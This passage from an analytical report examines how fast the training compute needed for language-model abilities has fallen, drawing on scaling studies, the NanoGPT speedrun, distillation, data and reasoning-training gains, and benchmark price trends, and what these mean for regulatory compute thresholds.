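The 29× figure probably relies on a little extrapolation. The fitted line implies that an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach the stricter target, but the largest LSTM in the experiment used only about 10^17 FLOP, as estimated with the usual formula. Still, the gap clearly widens within the range the researchers tested. The modern and early Transformers, by contrast, had almost the same exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so the smaller changes made since 2017 seem to shift the curve without changing its slope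 much.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

Developers achieved another gain that grows with compute by correcting a mistake in how they split a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into model size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate, close to C^0.5. Researchers call this scaling law "Chinchilla" after the model Hoffmann's team trained.

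Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace much of the discrepancy to Kaplan's study leaving out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and using small models, in which those parameters make up a large share of the total. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then arrived at the Chinchilla result by correcting how they counted the last layer's compute, how long they warmed up the learning rate, and how they tuned the optimizer at each scale.

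To estimate how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct. At 10^24 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula, with the constants they use, gives about 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. They calculate that switching to the Chinchilla formula gives a compute efficiency gain of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. Any developer can apply the published correction, but one with a small compute budget gains very little from it.

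The historical gain is less certain than the calculated gain, because nobody knows which rule many developers followed before 2022. Kaplan's team also measured small models carefully and still got the trend for large ones wrong, which shows that extrapolating from small models can mislead.

### Rebuilding the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their fitted lines to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule improves efficiency by 352×. The Chinchilla correction multiplies that gain by 3.7, and all the changes that don't depend on scale multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. That total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements that nobody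 tested could explain the difference.

The two scale-dependent changes account for about 3.1 of the 3.5 factors of ten in this gain, or 88% on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP they matter much less, and all the innovations together may have produced only about a 20× gain over the decade. Hardware improved by about 32× in ten years if it followed Moore's law, so better algorithms may have contributed less than better chips at that scale.

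The weak point is how far the conclusion extrapolates beyond the experiments. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that an earlier version of the paper used runs below 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP, about 100 million times what the largest LSTM in the experiment used. Nobody has shown that the LSTM's line stays straight over that range.

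The total is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the slope, because the two exponents differ by only 0.026. When the researchers changed that gap by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without fixing that point, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, although part of that spread comes from moving the lines away from the measured data. The total has also changed between versions of the paper. Epoch AI reported more than 20,000× from the early version, which extrapolated further, to 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930×, while the current version gives 3,360× for the same period.

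Two results are more robust than the estimate of the total gain. The scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variant the researchers tried, and the gains at small scale were modest whichever way they measured them. The researchers also concede that an LSTM with better settings might close part of the gap, since few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, while the field spent years learning to scale Transformers.

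### The rate depends on the baseline

The measured rate of efficiency progress can depend on the baseline. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and afterwards only make their training runs larger. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, so measured efficiency rises every year if the baseline is an LSTM but stays flat if it is the 2018 Transformer. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers.

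In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) concludes that the eight-month halving time from the 2024 study is mostly an artefact of this kind. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core algorithm have raised efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his guess excludes gains from better data and from methods for handling long texts. But his point about the baseline is sound and matters for regulation.

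The right baseline for a compute threshold is the methods in use when legislators chose the number. In the example, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP with the 2018 Transformer still takes 10^25 FLOP in every later year, so legislators have no reason to lower the threshold, even though efficiency measured against LSTMs keeps rising. A forecast built on a long historical average of efficiency uses the wrong baseline, but a trend line fitted to the models that reached a fixed score with the least compute avoids this error.

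### Which other methods depend on scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sort methods into two groups. Compute-independent advances help about equally at every scale, while compute-dependent ones improve large models but do little for small models or even make them worse. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50× for the Transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts designs, which they class as compute-dependent. Their estimate for rotary encoding and layer normalisation, which they class as compute-independent, is about 1.7× each.

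They then tested some of these methods in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Method | Their classification | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (each token looks back at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
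| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (faster attention code) | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The improvement in the first two rows, which Sanderson and colleagues take as support for their framework, is weak evidence for it. Neither method beat the baseline at either size, the sizes differ only by a factor of about two, and the team stopped every run after 50,000 steps, when a full run takes about 600,000. The entry for sparse attention in the larger model also looks wrong. Sparse attention reached a lower error than the baseline there, so by the paper's definition its gain should be at least 1.

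The bottom row fits the framework badly, because the combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half as the model grew. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a comparison of ten carefully tuned optimizers. The best ones trained a model of 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a model of 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast. Earlier papers had claimed speedups of up to 2×, partly because they compared new optimizers with a poorly tuned baseline.

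By contrast, the gain from mixture-of-experts designs seems to grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2×, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two later studies in which it grows. Their estimates differ widely, with one putting the gain at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at 10^20 FLOP. If the gain does grow with compute, the 3,360× reconstruction understates how much of the overall gain depends on scale.

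### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since 2024, entrants in a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun have tried to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They must all use the same text collection, and in the main track the model may use about 124 million parameters per token, roughly as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Every record comes with its code and training curve, which companies rarely publish for commercial models.

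METR (2026) puts the total speedup at 31×. It attributes 6.7× to ideas that entrants imported from elsewhere, 3.0× to ideas they adapted, and 1.6× to ideas they invented. These speedups measure training time, but a legal threshold counts only FLOP. FlashAttention, for example, cut training time from 484 to 320 minutes in the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues tested, without reducing the operations needed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) had AI systems estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that nearly all the time saved in the speedrun came from using fewer operations, with other savings contributing only about 1.1×.

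Gundlach puts the rate at about 1.6× a year, which depends on the choice of dates. He spreads the 31× gain over the seven years from GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026 because the competition's target corresponds to GPT-2's performance. That assumes the competition's 2024 starting point was no more efficient than GPT-2 itself. Over the roughly two years of the competition, the same gain would be more than 5× a year. But METR's breakdown suggests that this would overstate new progress, since entrants could begin by importing years of published ideas.

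Including better data raises Gundlach's total from about 30× to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. The extra factor of ten comes from a replication of the smallest GPT-2. The replication matched the original on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, after training on fewer than 10 billion tokens instead of an estimated 100 billion. That estimate could be well off because OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its data. Some of the saving also comes from not repeating the same text, and Gundlach attributes only 2–4× to better text itself.

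A small, fixed target invites over-fitting. After enough attempts, entrants will find settings that work only for this model, text and chips. Gundlach reports that the competition's founder, Keller Jordan, does not expect some of the tricks to work in larger models. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) illustrates how thoroughly people can now search such a benchmark. The company had AI agents make about 10,000 runs on a version of the task that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and its settings, and they cut the record by 2%, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

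The methods behind the records gave similar, slightly smaller gains in a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so over-fitting does not explain all of the improvement. A model of that size is still far smaller than those that current thresholds cover.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) describes an experiment that is harder to over-fit. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because prediction error is not comparable across datasets. Better recipes raised efficiency by 1.24× a year and better data by 1.51×. Together they raised it by 1.57× a year, so these gains also fall short of their product, about 1.87×.

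| Evidence from small runs | Period | Algorithms alone, per year | With better data, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, interpolated to 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.58× | not tested |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Patel and Han, up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.24× | 1.57× |

The three figures near 1.6× don't confirm each other, because the one from Patel and Han includes data and the other two don't. The figure of 1.58× also includes the invention of the Transformer, which falls outside the other two periods. For 2019 to 2023, where the first two rows overlap, the total gain would be 2.85× based on the experiments and 6.77× at the speedrun's rate. Gundlach suspects over-fitting, though he also thinks his own experiments missed some innovations. All the studies give rates well below the several-fold annual gains estimated from released models.

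### What this means for a threshold

This difference could have causes other than efficiency improving faster at large scale. The estimates from released models also include some gains from post-training and distillation, which these experiments do not test. The released models are also more capable, and the benchmarks are harder. Patel and Han expect that they would have got very different numbers on tests of coding or problem-solving. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues suggest that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too few models to test this and assumed the same rate at every scale.

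If gains do grow with scale, one annual rate cannot describe how quickly the compute needed to train different abilities falls. Suppose a new method improves on today's as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, and reduces the compute for one ability from 10^25 FLOP to 10^24. For a lesser ability that now takes 10^22 FLOP, the same relationship gives a gain of only about 1.4×, which reduces the compute to about 7 × 10^21. A rate measured near the EU's threshold would therefore overstate progress for small training runs. A forecast in which the compute for a dangerous ability repeatedly falls tenfold would also overstate progress, because each fall moves the ability to a scale where such methods help less.

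Forethought draws a related conclusion about proposals to cap the size of training runs. One proposal would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithm research to protect it, assuming that the compute needed for a given ability falls 3× a year. If most past gains came from methods that need large runs, the cap alone would hold back more progress than the proposal assumes, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Josephson (2025), who worked on the study by Sanderson and colleagues, stresses the opposite risk in an account of that study, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* Methods that work at every scale can produce significant gains below any threshold, which makes it hard to choose one.

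The direct evidence for gains that grow with scale comes mainly from one comparison of Transformers and LSTMs at tiny scale. The Chinchilla correction adds a calculation based on larger experiments. Developers have already made both changes, so neither will reduce the compute that today's abilities require. The optimizer results suggest that future improvements may not favour large runs, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection also matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. If better data is now the main source of progress, small developers could catch up faster than the Transformer's history suggests. Epoch AI notes that abilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. This gives the possibility some support, because better data explains the improvement more easily than gains that depend on scale.

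Reinforcement learning for reasoning may matter more than any of these. Forethought thinks it probably works better at larger scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce the successes, but concedes that nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. For now, a regulator has no good grounds for applying a rate estimated from the largest training runs to developers who train with a thousandth of the compute, because the rate could be too high or too low for them.

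## Comparisons of individual models

Trend lines and small experiments leave doubt about models of the size that laws cover. Comparing two finished models can settle a narrower question. If a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP can do what once took 10^25 FLOP, then the smaller amount is enough for that ability, whatever the average rate of progress.

Comparing a single pair of models is a poor way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, because the two models usually come from developers with different data and skill. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an extreme example. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched the HellaSwag score of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. If this pair showed a trend, algorithmic efficiency would have fallen tenfold in two years. Byrnes thinks the training text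 is a plausible cause, since Gopher was trained on about twenty times as much material from books.

### gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the two took the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college-level knowledge.

Epoch AI converted the higher score into an efficiency gain by looking at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It used that relationship to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the new score, which gave a gain of about 2–5× a year. Over five years this compounds to between 32× and 3,100×, so the total gain is uncertain by a factor of about a hundred even with training compute held equal.

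OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) allows a rough check of the claim that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 used equal compute. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and gpt-oss-20b took slightly more than a tenth of that, or a little over 210,000 hours. If each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations a second, a common rate in large runs, gpt-oss-20b used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the usual estimate for GPT-3.

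The two models differ greatly in how that compute was divided between model size and training data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The newer model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters for each token. The usual formula for training compute implies that it trained on about 14 trillion tokens, though OpenAI says only "trillions".

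Long reasoning explains little of the difference on MMLU. The model's score rises only from 80.4% at the lowest of its three reasoning settings to 85.3% at the highest. The choice of training text probably explains more. OpenAI says the dataset focused on science, coding and general knowledge, which suits a test like MMLU. The gain could therefore be smaller for an ability that OpenAI didn't train for.

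### Open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP

Several capable open-weight models fall well below the EU's threshold. In the table, the figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 come from the formula 6 × active parameters × tokens. The others come from chip-hours, assuming 400 trillion operations a second per chip.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training text or chip time | Estimated training compute |
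|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 3.6 billion | about 210,000 H100-hours | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 5.1 billion | 2.1 million H100-hours | up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 30 billion | about 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | about 15 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 30.84 million H100-hours | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |

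The token counts come from a commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead*. The commenter applies them to Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and to a later version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The figure for gpt-oss-120b is probably too high, because the model has only 5.1 billion active parameters and would have needed nearly 100 trillion tokens to use that much compute. Its chips may have run well below the assumed rate.

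The two methods give consistent results for DeepSeek-V3. According to Josephson, its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. To reach 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, each chip would need to sustain about 330 trillion operations a second, which is plausible.

Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3 and uses about eleven times as many parameters for each token. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, DeepSeek-V3's sparse design alone could account for the difference in compute. Josephson also credits DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention and its use of lower-precision arithmetic, but lower precision mainly saves time and memory and doesn't reduce the FLOP count.

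DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. R1 nearly matched the performance of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months of o1's release. Epoch AI finds this less surprising if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on the outputs of stronger models. The estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 covers only pre-training, but the later training would have needed more than twice that much compute to bring R1's total to 10^25 FLOP.

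GPT-4 is a useful older comparison. The commenter estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times the compute of Kimi K2, or roughly 3–6 × 10^26 FLOP. The blogger tmychow writes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. Together, these estimates would put GPT-4 well above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* rates models on an index that combines many benchmarks, much as the Rosetta Stone study did. GPT-4 scores 125.8, far below the ranges for Kimi K2 (140.4, range about 136–142) and gpt-oss-120b (139.6, range about 135–143).

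A threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore covers GPT-4 but misses at least two models that are clearly more capable on this index. Both date from mid-2025, so a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP can now produce a more capable model than either. The comparison doesn't show how fast the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell, because nobody knows how little an efficient developer would have needed in 2023.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

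The compute figures for some small models leave out a larger model's important contribution to their training. In distillation, a large "teacher" model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce those probabilities. These probabilities contain more information than the token that actually came next, so the student learns more from each passage.

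Distillation became popular as models grew expensive to run, according to Quanta Magazine. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and a year later other developers distilled it into DistilBERT, which has 40% fewer parameters. DistilBERT needed about 3% of BERT's training compute for nearly the same capabilities, which looks like an efficiency gain of about 33×.

That gain depends on BERT already existing. If training BERT took 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT took 3, producing the first DistilBERT from scratch took 103, slightly more than BERT alone. More generally, the full cost of each student is

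S + T / n

where S is the student's own training compute, T is the teacher's, and n is the number of students that share the teacher. With ten students like DistilBERT the full cost is 13 units each, and with a hundred it is 4. The calculation leaves out the smaller cost of running the teacher to produce its predictions.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues make the same distinction in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They give separate recipes for dividing compute between teacher and student, depending on whether the teacher already exists or the developer has to train it. They find that distillation has the advantage when the teacher already exists or serves many students.

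Synthetic data raises the same accounting problem. A model generates text, problems or worked solutions for training, and the developer can target a particular skill and discard bad examples. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example where synthetic data brought savings beyond those from distillation. Counting only the small model's training run leaves out the compute used to train and run the model that generated the data. Epoch AI points out that efficiency studies then show a large gain that is partly due to this omission. The problem may extend to leading models, since Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a later reasoning model, from GPT-4.5.

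For a regulator worried about an ability spreading, the student's own compute is the right figure as long as followers can obtain a strong model's outputs, which they can if the model is open-weight or publicly sold. The full figure matters for a developer that has to start without a teacher. Which figure applies depends on how well companies can prevent others from copying their models, which a compute threshold does not affect.

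It is less clear whether distillation keeps lowering compute requirements year after year. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that distillation gives a one-time gain when developers first adopt it, after which small models improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that better teacher models allow more aggressive compression. For example, a 40-billion-parameter student with a new teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter student with an older one. The commenter largely accepted this for students of a fixed size. If Byrnes is right, distillation will keep reducing the compute needed to catch up as long as frontier models improve.

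### Data or algorithms

The Phi models are also part of a broader argument that most "algorithmic" progress is progress in data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. He considers their designs and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the gap mainly to training data that is larger and much closer to what the benchmarks test, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and Millidge expects that it would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't test.

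He also cites spending on training data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion, which he believes came mostly from AI developers. He admits that he offers no detailed evidence and relies on his experience in the field. He thinks better algorithms had begun to contribute more by 2025, mainly through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

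Millidge proposed settling the matter by training old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute. Patel and Han's experiment comes close to this. Over the full six years, they found gains of 12.0× from data and 3.7× from model recipes, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. This supports Millidge's view for small-scale pre-training, but the experiment didn't test the kind of data he emphasises. Most of the datasets were different selections from the same web archive, and the experiment didn't examine synthetic data or text written by paid experts.

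In the experiment, models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than models trained on an earlier dataset of web pages. Patel and Han think the benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, did little to measure what models learn from that material. How good a dataset is therefore depends on the ability being tested, and an efficiency gain that data produces on one test may not carry over to another.

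Gundlach disagrees with Millidge about small general models, because he counts the saving from not repeating text as better use of data rather than better data. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's claim about specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues don't settle the question either. In a discussion of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, one reader attributed to data the part of the historical gain that the experiments could not explain. A co-author replied that the Gundlach paper makes no such claim. It measures prediction error, whose relationship to performance on useful tasks is poorly understood. Another participant accepted most of Millidge's argument but argued that data progress "still counts", because AI companies can find a skill that their models lack, build training material for it, and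 repeat the process for most jobs in the economy.

Byrnes uses a narrower definition of algorithmic progress. He separates changes to the core learning method from four other kinds of improvement: methods for handling long texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data (including distillation), and changes, such as reasoning, that he doesn't think belong on an efficiency scale. His estimate of less than 10× since 2018 applies only to the core method.

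Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy puts the training cost at about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core method, 2.5× from tuning and 8× from data. Only the improvements in method and data would clearly reduce the number of operations. Together they give 40× over seven years, or about 1.7× a year, which is in line with the small-scale experiments. Because he fitted these guesses to the total, they show only that his account is consistent with the nanochat result.

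Some readers thought Byrnes's core category was too small. One listed more than a dozen methods in DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and Byrnes raised his estimate partly in response. Gundlach replied that his team's paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, before many of these methods appeared. Another reader objected that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning should count as efficiency gains, because they let a small model match a larger one that lacks them. This reader also doubted that anyone can separate data from algorithms here, since reinforcement learning data is useless without the method.

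The case for including post-training is stronger when setting a training threshold, because a regulator needs to know how much compute is enough for a given capability, and post-training can change that amount greatly. Byrnes's narrow figure is more useful for forecasting, because it suggests that developers trying to catch up need good data, or access to a strong teacher model, at least as much as new model designs.

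### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, individual post-training techniques usually improved performance as much as a 5× to 30× increase in training compute would. The survey looked for published successes on particular benchmarks, so it is better evidence of what a technique could do than of the average gain. It also predates the reasoning methods that have since transformed post-training.

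OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows the effect of those methods on a leading model. Each earlier GPT model had used far more training compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding.

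Pre-training still improved models, but post-training had become a way to improve them with much less compute. Using Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, tmychow estimated how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, given ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 improved by at least that much.

Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning techniques reduce the training compute needed by roughly a factor of ten, though this estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that used to need $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and now needs only $20 million of pre-training with the same amount of post-training.

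OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the experimental compute and perhaps the training data to do so under pressure from competitors.

Savings on this scale can't continue for long, because they came from expanding a part of training that had used very little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it in eight months, and any further increase adds substantially to the total. OpenAI's statement that o3 took ten times as much compute as o1, cited in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, is one sign of how quickly developers expanded post-training.

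All these comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. A later developer that knows the successful recipe can skip many of those experiments, so the final run is still the better guide to how much compute it takes to catch up.

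A regulator ranking OpenAI's models by training compute would probably place GPT-4.5 above its more capable successor. GPT-4.5's training compute is roughly estimated at 3–6 × 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with a tenth of that compute would still exceed the EU's threshold but fall below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### Computation spent at the time of use

Reasoning training also teaches a model to use long answers well, which moves part of the computation from training to each use of the model. For example, gpt-oss-20b scores 37.1% without tools on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, at its lowest reasoning setting, 72.1% at the middle one and 91.7% at the highest. Its training compute is the same at all three settings, so a statement about what 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training can achieve needs to specify how long the model may reason.

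OpenAI reports that the model uses an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem at its highest setting. With 3.6 billion active parameters and two operations per active parameter per token, that is about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP per problem. Solving about two billion such problems would take as much compute as training the model did. A company with millions of customers may well reach that volume, but for one person with a harmful project the extra computation is a very small obstacle. Long projects that need thousands of attempts, or a much larger model, would take more compute.

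Developers can also reduce the computation a model needs at the time of use. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that gpt-oss-120b used 21 million tokens to complete the company's set of benchmarks, about half as many as o3 and a quarter as many as o4-mini. It also used fewer than Kimi K2, which is not a reasoning model. Regulators therefore cannot rely on high computation at the time of use as a safeguard for models below a training threshold, and they should test such models at their highest reasoning setting.

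## Benchmarks, prices and lags in mathematics, code, science and cyber tasks

Few studies measure whether the training compute needed for an ability falls faster in one subject than in another. A developer trains a general-purpose model once for all subjects, so the same compute figure applies to its mathematics, code and chemistry. (Specialised biology and weather models are easier to compare because each has its own training run.) The compute needed for a fixed score could still fall faster in mathematics than in writing, if better methods help more with mathematics. A regulator worried about one dangerous ability would want the rate for that ability.

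Most of the evidence by subject does not measure training compute. Prices track the cost of using a model, lags track how long open-weight developers take to match closed models, and subject scores track ability without regard to compute. The closest measurement is an estimate of how much reasoning training was worth on different benchmarks.

### The gain from reasoning training

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to the score on one benchmark. Then they paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from and calculated:

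gain = (compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score) / (compute of the ordinary model)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o1 scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with nine times the compute of GPT-4o, its likely starting point. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, two tests based on high-school mathematics competitions, and for Anthropic's step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were equivalent to multiplying compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

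Some of that range could come from differences between subjects. With its largest reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. But gains also varied within mathematics. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH. So a gap between one mathematics test and one science test is weak evidence of a gap between the subjects.

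Ho and Berg also compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every benchmark for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others. Reasoning helped little on GeoBench, which tests models on identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, the early version of o1, was little better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing.

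On a logarithmic scale, about half of the gain in the Claude models came from training and half from letting the model think for longer when answering, so a tenfold gain would be roughly 3× from each. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer, so the second half requires more compute each time the model answers. The estimate could also be too low, because newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute. This makes the fitted curve too steep and understates how much compute the older approach would have needed.

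The tenfold figure describes a single step that developers took in 2024 and 2025, not an annual rate.

### Price declines on six benchmarks

Prices are public, so researchers have far more data on them than on training compute. Epoch AI collected prices per token and scores on six benchmarks up to early 2025. For each level of performance reached by a record-setting model, it listed the models that later matched that level at a new lowest price, then fitted a line to the logarithm of price over time. Prices fell by 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×.

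Epoch AI's published fitted prices give the following annual rates. The two figures for mathematics at GPT-4 Turbo's level come from MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, and from the harder MATH level 5.

| Level to match | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (MATH tests) | Code (HumanEval) | Human preference (Chatbot Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9× | – | 18× | 9× | 10× |
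| GPT-4 | 16× | 42× | 73× | 37× | 75× |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36× | 46× | 170× and 160× | – | 245× |
| GPT-4o | – | 860× | 700× on both | – | 180× |

The price of GPT-4 Turbo-level performance fell more than three times as fast in mathematics as in science, but the price of GPT-4o-level performance fell slightly faster in science. Across science, mathematics and human preference, the rate of decline varies more between performance levels than between areas at the same level.

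The higher levels also cover later dates, so the effects of difficulty and time period can't be separated in the table. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate rose from 50× to 200× a year, even though some of the levels were old.

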